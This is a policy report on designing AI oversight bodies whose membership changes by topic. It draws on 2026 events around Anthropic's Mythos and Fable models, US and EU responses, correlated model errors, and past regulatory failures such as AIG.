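# Oversight bodies whose membership changes by topic, for AI risks that cross sectors

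## What is a variable-composition oversight body?

Suppose a company sells one AI model to a bank, a hospital and a software firm. Bank staff ask it about mortgage rules, the hospital uses it to draft notes for patients' records, and the software firm uses it to find security flaws in code, a skill equally useful for breaking into computer systems. In most countries, a financial supervisor oversees the bank, a health authority oversees the hospital and a security agency deals with the break-ins, but there may be no one responsible for overseeing the model itself.

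A variable-composition oversight body is a standing body whose participants change with the topic or the case, under rules set in advance. It is one way to assign responsibility for AI risks that cross sectors. Health officials take part when the question concerns hospital notes, and security officials when it concerns break-ins, while the body keeps the same staff and files. Participants also change when a minister calls an emergency meeting and invites whoever seems useful, but nothing carries over from the last meeting, and no rule stops the minister from leaving out an awkward agency.

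### Why oversight usually follows the sector

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that companies build into products in many sectors. The EU's AI Act of 2024 made this a legal category, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a study of places that host no frontier AI developer. Under the Act's definition, such a model is trained on a large amount of data, shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The last feature makes trouble for regulators, because a bank's assistant and a hospital's note-taker may come from different suppliers under different contracts and share only the underlying model.

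A sector regulator is a public authority responsible for one field, such as banking, medicines or energy. Governments have left most AI oversight with sector regulators, usually because of their expertise. Google made this argument in 2023, when a US government agency asked for comments on AI accountability. According to Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'*, the company wanted finance and health care to stay with regulators who know those fields, because rules from a new general agency would not adapt to such different settings. Google sells the models and has an obvious interest in who regulates them, but the argument is good. A model that gets one detail in a thousand wrong is a nuisance when it drafts marketing copy but dangerous when it copies out a drug dose, and judging how dangerous takes medical knowledge.

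Governments' reliance on existing offices explains at least as much. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the governance bodies they mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and that incident-reporting duties use channels borrowed from other regimes. Those offices also had companies within their jurisdiction to oversee. For example, a Chilean regulator can inspect a Chilean bank, but the developer of the bank's model is abroad, where Chile cannot license or tax it.

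Some governments have chosen to leave AI oversight to existing sector regulators. In its AI framework of March 2026, the White House opposes any new federal AI regulator and points Congress to existing agencies and industry standards, according to Digital Health Insights. The United Kingdom also still relies on its sector regulators (Howse, 2026, *Gates's call for AI coordination tests UK's sector-led model*).

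The EU has partly broken with the pattern. In 2023, while its lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, a note from the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member governments meet, proposed leaving ordinary AI systems to national authorities and creating a more centralised system for general-purpose models. That is roughly what happened. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, now enforces the rules on general-purpose models, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes. But the Act has financial regulators supervise AI in finance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes this choice to the poor fit between the Act's general duties and sector-specific rules. So in the EU, the AI Office oversees the model in the example, while financial regulators still oversee the bank.

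A cross-sector risk is one whose causes or effects lie in the fields of two or more regulators. A blind spot is a risk that no authority sees in full, because each sees only its own part. According to Schwab and colleagues, blind spots arise because training fixes a model's capabilities and every system built on the model inherits them, but no single application reveals them all.

### Seats, people and votes

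"Changing the members" can mean several things, and a good deal depends on which one a designer has in mind.

The institutions that hold seats may change with the topic. For example, the medicines regulator may have a seat when the topic is hospital notes but not when it is mortgages. This is the strongest sense of the phrase, because an institution without a seat loses both its say in decisions and its access to the papers.

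Alternatively, the member institutions can stay the same while each sends a different person for each topic. A health ministry might hold a permanent seat and fill it with a hospital specialist one month and a computer-security officer the next. In the Council of the EU, a well-known example, the same 27 governments always take part but send different ministers depending on the subject. A milder version rotates the staff. *Options for an AI Governance Entity* (2023), a set of designs for a US authority from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, includes a small permanent core with "a rotating cadre" of fellows from companies and universities who would do the analysis. The memo warns that fellows bring conflicts of interest, and that worries about intellectual property could put companies off submitting their tools for review.

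Voting rights may also change, even where attendance does not. The *AI Council Toolkit*, an anonymous and undated template for councils that review AI projects inside an organisation, has a council call in specialists, such as a clinical expert, for particular reviews without giving them standing membership or a vote. The template is weak evidence of what organisations do, since it doesn't show who uses it, but it clearly separates advising from voting.

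These choices can be combined, with different effects. If every regulator attends every meeting and only the votes change by topic, the body would greatly reduce blind spots, because everyone hears every discussion, and would leave each decision to the people who know the field. Regulators would also spend many more hours in meetings. Changing the seats by topic would save that time, but a bank supervisor would never hear about a strange error in a hospital's notes, even though the same error may be about to appear at a bank.

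### From one fixed line-up to a new panel each time

The simplest design is a fixed membership. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) proposes a US commission of perhaps five members that would have to consult others, such as the Secretary of Defense, in certain cases. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes a smaller scheme, for a body that would read AI organisations' answers about who controls their systems and publish which answers hold up. It would have one seat each for AI safety research, law or supervision, institutional investment, a field with mature accountability practice such as public health, and "a deploying sector", meaning one that uses AI. A fixed body cannot change who holds that last seat to suit the topic, so a banker appointed to it would still hold it when the question is about hospitals.

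A body can soften this by having core members who take part in every topic and inviting guests. The EU's Advisory Forum on AI works along these lines. According to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* page, the forum's permanent members include the EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies and three standards organisations, and the AI Office may invite other interested parties as observers.

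Bodies further along the range have rules that list in advance every configuration, or line-up, in which they can meet. The Council of the EU, for example, has one for farm ministers and another for finance ministers. An AI body of this kind might have finance, health and security configurations. It would also need a way to hold a joint configuration, in which two or more line-ups meet on a question that falls to each of them, such as a fault in a model that affects both a bank and a hospital.

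In its most variable form, the body sets up a new panel for each case or firm. Bank supervisors already do something like this in supervisory colleges, where the authorities that oversee an international bank meet to discuss it. The AI equivalent would be a panel for each large developer or serious incident.

A government can also name a lead agency instead of convening a shared body. The lead agency is responsible for a case in which other authorities also have a part. Under the AI Act, the AI Office comes close to this role for general-purpose models, though it must coordinate with national authorities when coercive measures are needed on a member state's territory. Interagency councils, through which several departments or agencies of one government coordinate, can have almost any of these designs, depending on their rules. Outsiders cannot always easily tell which design a country has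 chosen. Ireland, for instance, is creating a National AI Office to coordinate its 13 designated authorities, according to a policy brief from the think tank interface. The powers that office gets will determine whether it leads the authorities or only serves as their secretariat.

A body whose membership changes by topic is open to two kinds of error. Misrouting means sending a question to members who lack the competence it needs. Forum shopping means steering a question to the members most likely to give the answer one wants. For example, a developer on good terms with finance officials might describe every problem as a banking problem. A body with a fixed membership avoids both errors, but it will be short of knowledge on the same topics every time they come up.

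### What the body is there to do

Oversight covers at least five activities: gathering information, assessing it, advising, deciding and enforcing. Sunstein's commission would do nearly all of them. It would investigate and require periodic reports from AI companies, assess dangers within 90 days of its creation, make rules, issue emergency orders and impose civil penalties. Sunstein leaves open whether it should also issue licenses. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, instead divide the work among four separate institutions. They list eight functions that international institutions might perform, from research on AI safety to controlling inputs such as computing power. One institution would build scientific consensus, for example, while another would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance.

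The activities overlap more than a list of them suggests. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* treats supervision as giving regulatory staff both powers to gather information and significant discretion in using them. Under this arrangement, the official who reads a company's files often also decides, quietly, whether anything happens next.

Many existing AI bodies nonetheless hold only the early powers on the list. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page describes the EU's Scientific Panel as a pool of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities. Its members can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, may evaluate models themselves, but others make the decisions. Schwab and colleagues report a similar separation outside the EU, where almost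 every evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on what it finds.

The effect of changing a body's members depends on whether they advise, decide or enforce. Changing the advisers carries little risk, because decision-makers who get a poor briefing from the wrong specialist can ask for another. Changing the people who decide is more serious because it can change the outcome, which is what makes forum shopping worthwhile. Enforcement is harder still. A bank supervisor's power to fine a bank comes from a statute, and it does not pass to a health official who sits on the same body. Unless a legislature gives the body powers of its own, changing its members changes only which authorities are present to use the powers they already have. A designer might therefore do best to draw clinicians or bankers from a large pool to assess a model, and keep the same few people to decide.

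### Who has proposed it for AI

There is little trace of a detailed proposal for a public AI oversight body whose seats change with the topic. Related ideas exist under several names, some of which sound like the same thing.

The closest related idea is "variable geometry", the phrase Canadian prime minister Mark Carney uses for forming different coalitions of states for different issues. Daley applies it to AI in *Carney's Variable Geometry Needs Constraints in the AI Age*, arguing that a country needs different partners to secure its chip supply than it does for model safety. Unlike a variable-composition body, these coalitions are separate and have no standing body behind them. Daley worries that without constraints this flexibility turns into drift, and proposes baselines that hold across every coalition, including on the rule of law and procurement. A variable-composition body also risks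 drift, and its rules are set in advance to prevent it.

In 2023, Google used "hub-and-spoke" to describe a central agency, such as the US standards institute NIST, that informs the sector regulators while they keep their powers. Pinsent Masons' *AI governance hub advocated by UK business group* reports that the Confederation of British Industry, a business lobby, has asked for an "AI governance hub" in the United Kingdom on similar grounds, fearing overlap and fragmentation if sector regulators act alone. In both schemes, the hub stays the same whatever the topic. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a separate, industry-funded organisation for the most advanced models, under government oversight, while everyday uses would stay under existing law. The organisation's board would have independent directors and industry representatives, and its seats would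 not change with the topic either.

*A Call for Modular Multistakeholder AI Governance* (Riley and Bommelaer de Leusse, 2025) describes "modular governance", in which specialised bodies each take on one problem, such as common standards for assessing AI systems. A variable-composition body would instead be a single body whose membership changes by topic. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) goes further than modular governance and argues against consolidating international AI governance at all.

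Two documents describe small-scale versions of a body whose membership changes by topic. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommends a standing committee of experts with working groups under it, each with a chair from the committee and a vice-chair who knows the area in question. The working groups would vary by topic, but the panel's task is scientific assessment and it would not make decisions about models. The *AI Council Toolkit* goes further by including a voting seat for "business operations" that rotates with the use cases under review. This is the most literal version of the idea to be found, but it is an unsigned template for an organisation's internal committee.

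The rest of the literature mostly covers other aspects of membership. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of a proposed international body, compares fifteen governance arrangements by whom they admit: states that share certain values, states with certain capabilities, the states of a region, or everyone. It does not compare them by which members attend for which topic. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assesses 24 countries, defines coordinated governance by clear divisions of responsibility and shared evidence, but does not include who should take part in that definition. According to Virtualization Review's *AI's Double Warning* (2026), Bill Gates wants national bodies that can set priorities across agencies, because existing ones were not designed for a technology that affects ten fields at once,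 from taxation to elections. Such a body could have any of the designs above.

Within a single country, the debate is usually about whether to have one central authority or several sectoral ones. The ADAPT Centre (2025), an Irish research centre, wrote that for Ireland, spreading the work among sector bodies may give better access to their expertise but makes coordination harder, while a single authority can build skills that apply across fields. A body whose membership changes by topic is meant to provide some of the benefits of each.

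*Foundations for the Future* (2021), a paper on building institutions for AI governance, warns that new institutions are hard to change once they exist, and that their initial make-up will constrain or catalyse whatever comes later. It also expresses doubt that anyone can forecast which frameworks AI will need. A legislature that wants a body whose membership can change would therefore have to write the rules for changing it at the start, before knowing which topics will come up.

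## How can one general-purpose model create risks in several sectors at once?

One general-purpose model can create risks in several sectors by at least five routes. Many sectors can lose service at once if they rely on the same provider. A flaw in the model can appear in every product that uses it. People in different fields can make the same mistakes because they rely on the same answers. A general ability, such as finding flaws in software, can threaten sectors that have not bought any AI. Harm in one sector can also spread to others that depend on it. An oversight body's rules about who attends a meeting depend on some idea of how these risks spread.

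### Five routes

Most companies access large models over the internet, while the developer runs them. A bank and a hospital that have never dealt with each other can therefore lose the same model at once if the developer turns it off. This happened on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, switched off its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. The US government had barred foreign nationals from using them without a licence, and Anthropic could not separate those users from others at short notice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a commercial model used by hundreds of millions of people. The controls kept both models offline for 18 days, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers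 had a fallback, and there is no public count of how much the shutdown harmed banks or hospitals. The episode is good evidence that one decision can cut off every sector at once, but weak evidence of how much harm that does.

A model's flaws also carry over into the products built on it. A company that builds on someone else's model usually adds its own instructions and filters without changing the model itself. Wording that gets the model to ignore its safety rules, called a jailbreak, may therefore work in both a bank's assistant and a hospital's note-taker, unless one of them has a filter that catches it. A report of a jailbreak in Fable 5 led to the June shutdown. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was, saying the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. But Anthropic also suspects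 that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Ordinary software has had the same problem. In 2021, attackers exploited Log4j, a free logging tool inside a great many products, and US officials and companies spent months finding and fixing the affected software, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. A developer can correct a model it hosts for every product at once, but it can't do that for copies that companies have downloaded and run themselves.

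People who rely on the same model can make the same mistakes without an attack or a fault that anyone would report. Independent errors by a thousand clerks partly cancel out, but clerks who all consult one model tend to go wrong in the same direction. Changing supplier may help less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on the questions from two public leaderboards and on a task of screening job applicants' résumés. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when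 they came from different companies.

The study used test questions and résumés, so the 60% does not carry over to mortgage advice or patients' notes. It also compared different models. Two products built on the same model presumably share more errors than that, though their different instructions will make some of their answers differ. Financial officials already worry about a similar problem in markets. In the speech *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's deputy governor Breeden (2026) warned that AI trading agents that respond alike to the same trigger could make a market panic worse. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and others to find out which features of the agents cause herding.

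A general-purpose model can create risks in sectors that don't use it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview publicly because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software. According to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an essay by the law student Ovais Rehman Shah in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Hospitals, banks and power companies all run that software. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access through a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. That gave them limited time, since freely downloadable models lag the best closed ones by perhaps four to eight months, according to Breeden. Publishing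 a repair also helps attackers, who can use it to identify the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't yet installed the repair.

Finally, sectors depend on each other. A hospital needs electricity, telephones and a way to get paid, so an attack on any of these can delay treatment. In February 2024, an attack that did not involve AI hit Change Healthcare, a company that processes insurance claims and payments for much of the US health system. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reported delays in approving necessary care and warned that some hospitals might be unable to pay their clinicians. In a public comment, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that dependence on a few outside providers makes the whole health sector fragile. An attack that used AI would spread through the same connections, perhaps several at once.

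### The first warning went to banks

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about Mythos. They invited the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), and JPMorgan's could not come. Bessent and Powell did not need formal power to call the meeting, since bankers rarely refuse an invitation from their supervisors. The meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement.

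No hospital, power company or health official appears in the accounts of the meeting, although none of the flaws Anthropic had published related specifically to financial institutions. Anthropic had also been consulting the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose work covers all critical services, so the government had a way to reach the other sectors.

There are decent reasons for starting with banks. A few of them matter to the whole financial system, the Federal Reserve already has examiners who know them, and their chiefs can meet in one room. The United States has no equivalent group of hospitals. The Bank of Canada also met its country's large lenders that week, and the Bank of England planned a meeting with banks and insurers. But this meant that the sector with the strongest supervisor got the earliest warning, although the flaws were in software that everyone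 uses.

In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Shah proposes that the financial regulators and CISA jointly issue rules for such meetings. The rules would set out what justifies a meeting and who must attend, including large energy and health organisations, and would require a written summary for those present. Shah answers the objection that supervisors prefer to leave no written record by pointing out that the banks' lawyers are now writing their own versions of what the meeting meant. The proposal resembles a variable-composition body in settling attendance in advance, but it changes only which companies are invited. The financial regulators and CISA would still choose the hospitals, and no health authority would have a seat.

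In May, trade associations from finance, health care, energy and technology sent the administration a joint letter asking for a shared response to AI cyber risk. Salivio (2026) reports in *US trade groups call for AI cyber risk coordination* that they wanted more structured contact among federal agencies, the bodies that manage risk in each sector, and companies.

### An executive order, an export ban and a summit

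President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), put the Treasury in charge of coordination. The Treasury Secretary had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The clearinghouse would check reported software flaws and decide which to repair first. The order also set up a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The NSA's director would decide which models qualified. Trump relied on the general authority of the presidency and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, so nobody gained the power to stop a release.

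The order mentions rural hospitals as an example of operators that should get help with their defences, but it never names the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The part on the voluntary framework allows for coordination with "other agencies, as appropriate", but the clause that creates the clearinghouse does not.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department did stop a release, using a different power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that imposes a licence requirement on a single company. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign staff in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company had about 90 minutes to comply.

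Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Both were strained, because the department had advised for years that using software remotely is not an export. The military-intelligence rule also concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered foreign nationals from everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who types a question and reads the reply never sees the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its code. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June.

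The published accounts describe no consultation with a financial, health or energy regulator before the letter went out. Commerce was acting on a security concern and understandably wanted to move fast. But the shutdown affected every sector that used the models, and no one whose job was to know those sectors appears to have taken part in the decision. Anthropic's position was that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set down in law.

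Commerce then lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic said the government had approved its use by US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, after the company had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. While the controls were in force, Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. If so, the controls did little to restrict the ability itself, which other companies' models also had.

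Leaders of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, met at Evian in France during the ban. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), dated 17 June, they asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI with financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information. The requests had no legal force. They did not involve health ministers, which is not very surprising because the whole statement concerned the economy. The only provision that could include other bodies was a vague one encouraging cybersecurity agencies to talk to "relevant institutions in existing G7 groups". iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the leaders also discussed a scheme to let trusted countries or companies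 use the American models despite the ban.

The clearinghouse opened in July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury manages it, and the White House (2026) said the other departments working on it are Homeland Security, through CISA, and the Department of War. Reuters, in Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), describes a group in which leading AI developers and essential service providers tell each other about flaws and avoid duplicating work. Makers of openly downloadable models also take part. Officials told reporters that Gold Eagle would use Mythos itself to look for flaws.

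HHS was again not on the list, even though US law makes it the lead agency for risks to the health sector's critical infrastructure, as HHS's *Protecting Critical Infrastructure from Cyberattacks* (2023) explains. A dispute with Anthropic doesn't explain its absence, because both HHS and the Treasury had moved to stop using Anthropic's products in March, and the Treasury went on to run the whole effort. The source for this is CryptoSlate's *Fed, Treasury warn banks*, which is not the strongest evidence because CryptoSlate is a cryptocurrency site. CISA was a partner in Gold Eagle but was not on the AI task force that the White House set up later, as Geller (2026) reported in October in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

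HHS's absence probably matters little for plain warnings, because CISA can warn hospitals as well as anyone. Deciding what to repair first is harder, because hospitals run a lot of old equipment and taking a system offline to repair it can disrupt care. An official in HHS's cyber division told ExecutiveGov that after an attack on a hospital, the division's staff try to find out how patients are affected and which systems are down. A group that ranks repairs for the whole country could use that knowledge before an attack.

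### What health authorities did

The clearest action by a health authority came from NHS England, which runs the country's public health service. On 29 April, it told staff to make its published source code private by default by 11 May. According to Patient Safety Learning, a UK charity, researchers with access to Mythos had reportedly warned NHS England that the model could expose weaknesses in open-source software across the health service. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) puts the number of affected code collections at several hundred.

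Others in the government disagreed. On 14 May, the Government Digital Service and the technology ministry published guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, in which they identified unrepaired weaknesses and slow repairs as the main danger. Publishing code does not create those weaknesses, though it may speed up an attacker's analysis a little. NHS England had the power to hide its own code, and perhaps good reason to be nervous, but it acted before the government's software specialists had given their answer on the security question. If the two had met in April, the disagreement would have come out before the order instead of two weeks after it.

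In the United States, there is little public evidence that HHS has acted on Mythos, and the health sector has mostly organised itself. Hospital leaders said in May that they wanted to be "at the table", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Awesome Capital's *Health systems said to welcome Anthropic cybersecurity collaboration* (2026) records that Anthropic widened Project Glasswing on 2 June to about 150 more organisations, including some in health care. CHAI, an industry coalition for health AI, set up a working group that aimed to publish guidance by the end of 2026, MedTech Dive reported. Anthropic therefore decided when hospitals could use the tool to defend themselves. It may well have chosen sensibly, but no public authority is accountable for that choice.

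### Who outside the United States could test the model

The UK's AI Security Institute was the only public body outside the United States to have tested Mythos directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The institute studies and tests models but does not regulate. Regulators elsewhere had to rely on what others told them. In late April, Germany's central bank called on the EU to demand access to Mythos, arguing that European banks could not otherwise test their systems against an attacker who had the model, The Next Web reported. The European Central Bank (ECB) held calls with banks' chief risk officers to ask how they were preparing.

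European Commission officials planned to ask for access to Anthropic's Mythos model at a meeting in San Francisco in late May, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The Commission's spokesman expected to be able to insist on access once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, as IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports. OpenAI, a rival developer, had meanwhile offered the Commission access to a new model. Anthropic invited the EU's cybersecurity agency to use Mythos, but on 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation had still not led to access after the American ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). A European oversight body would have had the same difficulty however good its rules about who attends, because none of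 its members could have examined the model.

### What one regulator can see

A sector regulator can usually question only the companies it supervises, so a bank supervisor sees some of the five routes more clearly than others.

| Route | What a bank supervisor can see | What it would need others to tell it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a provider | Which banks lose service, and which providers banks rely on | Whether hospitals and power companies rely on the same provider |
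| Copied flaw | A fault in one bank's product | Whether the fault lies in the model, and which other products have it |
| Shared mistakes | A pattern, if many banks get the same thing wrong | Whether the same weakness is behind errors in other fields |
| General ability | Attacks on banks, and how quickly banks repair their software | What the model can do, and who has it |
| Spread between sectors | Damage once it reaches the banks | The cause, while it is still in another sector |

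Breeden's speech suggests roughly how much a capable central bank can do alone. The Bank of England can test how banks would cope if many of them failed together, and it can ask whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services. But she also said that repairs must happen quickly at technology suppliers and in energy and telecoms, and a central bank has to ask others to make those repairs. She wanted central banks to draw on the AI security institutes' testing to understand what the models can do.

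Even when a regulator examines AI in its own sector, it may not be looking for risks that extend to other sectors. In a March opinion, the ECB (2026) noted that it has no mandate under the EU's AI Act for market surveillance, or checking that AI systems on the market follow the rules. It added that bank supervisors in general have different mandates and priorities from the authorities that do this work. A supervisor assessing whether a bank is sound can examine the bank's AI assistant closely and have no reason to ask whether a hospital uses the same model.

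Mistakes that a model repeats across sectors are the hardest to catch because nothing alerts anyone to them. A hospital records a wrong dose as a medical error, a bank files wrong mortgage advice as a complaint, and neither has a reason to share its records with the other. To spot the pattern, someone would have to compare the records and know which model was behind each error. Gold Eagle collects software flaws from every sector, so it can help with a general ability like that of Mythos, but it was not built to make this comparison. If a model misread patients' notes and loan papers in the same way, there would be no software flaw for Gold Eagle to collect.

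## What has gone wrong when separate authorities shared one risk?

Governments shared risks between separate authorities long before AI, and official inquiries have examined several of the resulting failures closely. In each case, it matters whether the right people were absent, or were present but lacked authority, information or a duty to act. Changing a body's members by topic helps only if someone was absent. The table applies this distinction to a fault in one AI model that a bank and a hospital both use.

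| What goes wrong | What it would look like | Would different members help? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone useful has no seat | Only financial officials meet, and nobody there understands hospital notes | Yes |
| No one has the power to act | Both regulators see the fault, but neither can give the developer orders | No, a legislature must grant the power |
| Several have the power, and each leaves it to the others | Each regulator assumes that the other is dealing with the developer | No, unless a rule says who must act |
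| The information exists but does not travel | The hospital's error reports never reach the bank's supervisor | Partly, if members must also share what they know |
| Everyone attends, but no one is in charge | Both regulators discuss the fault for months and decide nothing | No, and more members may slow things down |

### Why authorities share risks

The average US law gives authority to almost three executive agencies, according to *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, a study of agencies that make policy together. Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, lists fifteen federal agencies with a role in food safety and twelve in exports. It also repeats President Obama's joke that the Interior Department is in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department is in charge of them in salt water.

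Lawyers usually call this arrangement "shared regulatory space", the name Freeman and Rossi (2012) gave it in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*. ACUS, a federal body that recommends improvements to agencies' procedures, adopted the term because "redundant" would suggest that agencies are doing the same job twice. Often they are responsible for closely related parts of a larger job, like the supervisors of the bank and the hospital.

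Freeman and Rossi argue that merging agencies or abolishing some of their functions would not solve the problem. That seems right, since a merged agency would still have bank specialists and hospital specialists in different departments, and its jurisdiction would still adjoin another agency's. They recommend tools that keep the agencies separate, such as duties to consult, formal agreements and joint policymaking. But most joint policymaking in the United States is voluntary, according to *When we walk in the White House*, so agencies can often skip it when it doesn't suit them.

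Legislators can also write rules about who acts. Gersen (2014), in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, examines how Congress divided work between financial agencies after the 2008 crisis. As the names suggest, under what Gersen calls "either-or enforcement", either of two agencies can take a case but not both, and under "mother-may-I", one agency must go through another before it acts. Both schemes address the two rows of the table in which everyone is present and no one acts, but neither changes who attends a meeting.

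### AIG and the regulator it chose

The giant US insurer American International Group (AIG) nearly collapsed in September 2008 because of a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, that sold credit default swaps. The seller of a credit default swap collects a regular fee and promises to pay the buyer if a bond or loan goes bad. This is very like insurance, but nobody required AIG to set aside capital against its swaps, according to the findings of Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (ThinkAdvisor, 2011).

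AIG could owe money on the swaps before any bond defaulted, because its customers could demand collateral when the value of the contracts fell. In July 2007, Goldman Sachs demanded almost $2 billion, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011). In September 2008, the Federal Reserve helped AIG meet such demands, and taxpayers received a stake of about 80% in the company.

State insurance regulators understood contracts of this kind, but deregulation had barred them from overseeing the swaps (Insurance Journal, 2011). AIG as a group did have a federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which mainly oversaw savings banks and had taken on AIG in 2000 because AIG owned one. The OTS (2010) told Congress that this bank had total assets of $1.1 billion. AIG as a whole had about $1 trillion before the crisis.

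The Commission listed AIG's success in selecting a weak regulator, a case of forum shopping, among the reasons the company failed. Owning a small savings bank was enough to decide who supervised the whole group, so AIG never had to persuade anyone that swaps were a savings-bank matter.

How much the OTS could have done is disputed. The agency said its oversight of AIG Financial Products was limited because the market in credit derivatives was unregulated, according to *US regulation*, a report on Risk.net. It also pointed out that the subsidiary had been operating long before 2000. But its acting director, Scott Polakoff, accepted some responsibility before a Senate committee. He said the OTS had not fully assessed how badly AIG's instruments would suffer if markets fell or AIG's credit rating dropped, according to a report that Consumer Watchdog reproduced.

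So the insurance regulators had relevant knowledge but no power, and the OTS had a supervisory role and at least some power but had not understood the danger. Bringing them together might have helped a little, because an insurance regulator would probably have asked why AIG held no reserves against something so like an insurance policy. But the insurance regulators could not have ordered AIG to hold any, and the OTS would still have had to decide that the question was worth pursuing.

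Peter Wallison, a Republican member of the Commission, dissented. He wrote that the Commission had never found evidence that credit default swaps contributed significantly to the crisis, which he blamed on decades of government home-ownership policy (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). Even if he was right about what caused the wider crisis, AIG still needed a rescue, and its supervisor had still missed the problem.

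Congress abolished the OTS in its 2010 reforms and created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, in which financial regulators meet to look for risks like this one. But *AIG Remains in TARP* (2012), a report by the bailout programme's inspector general (SIGTARP), records that AIG had gone more than two years without a consolidated banking regulator for its non-insurance financial business, which it was still running, though on a much smaller scale. The authorities could bring AIG under closer supervision by formally designating it as important to the financial system, but they had not yet done so and had set no date for the decision.

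### Covid-19 and the UK's crisis committees

COBR is the committee in which the UK government handles terrorist attacks, floods and other major emergencies. The Prime Minister or a senior minister chairs it, and which ministers and officials attend depends on the emergency. COBR is an old and well-known example of a body whose membership changes with the topic, and the pandemic tested it severely.

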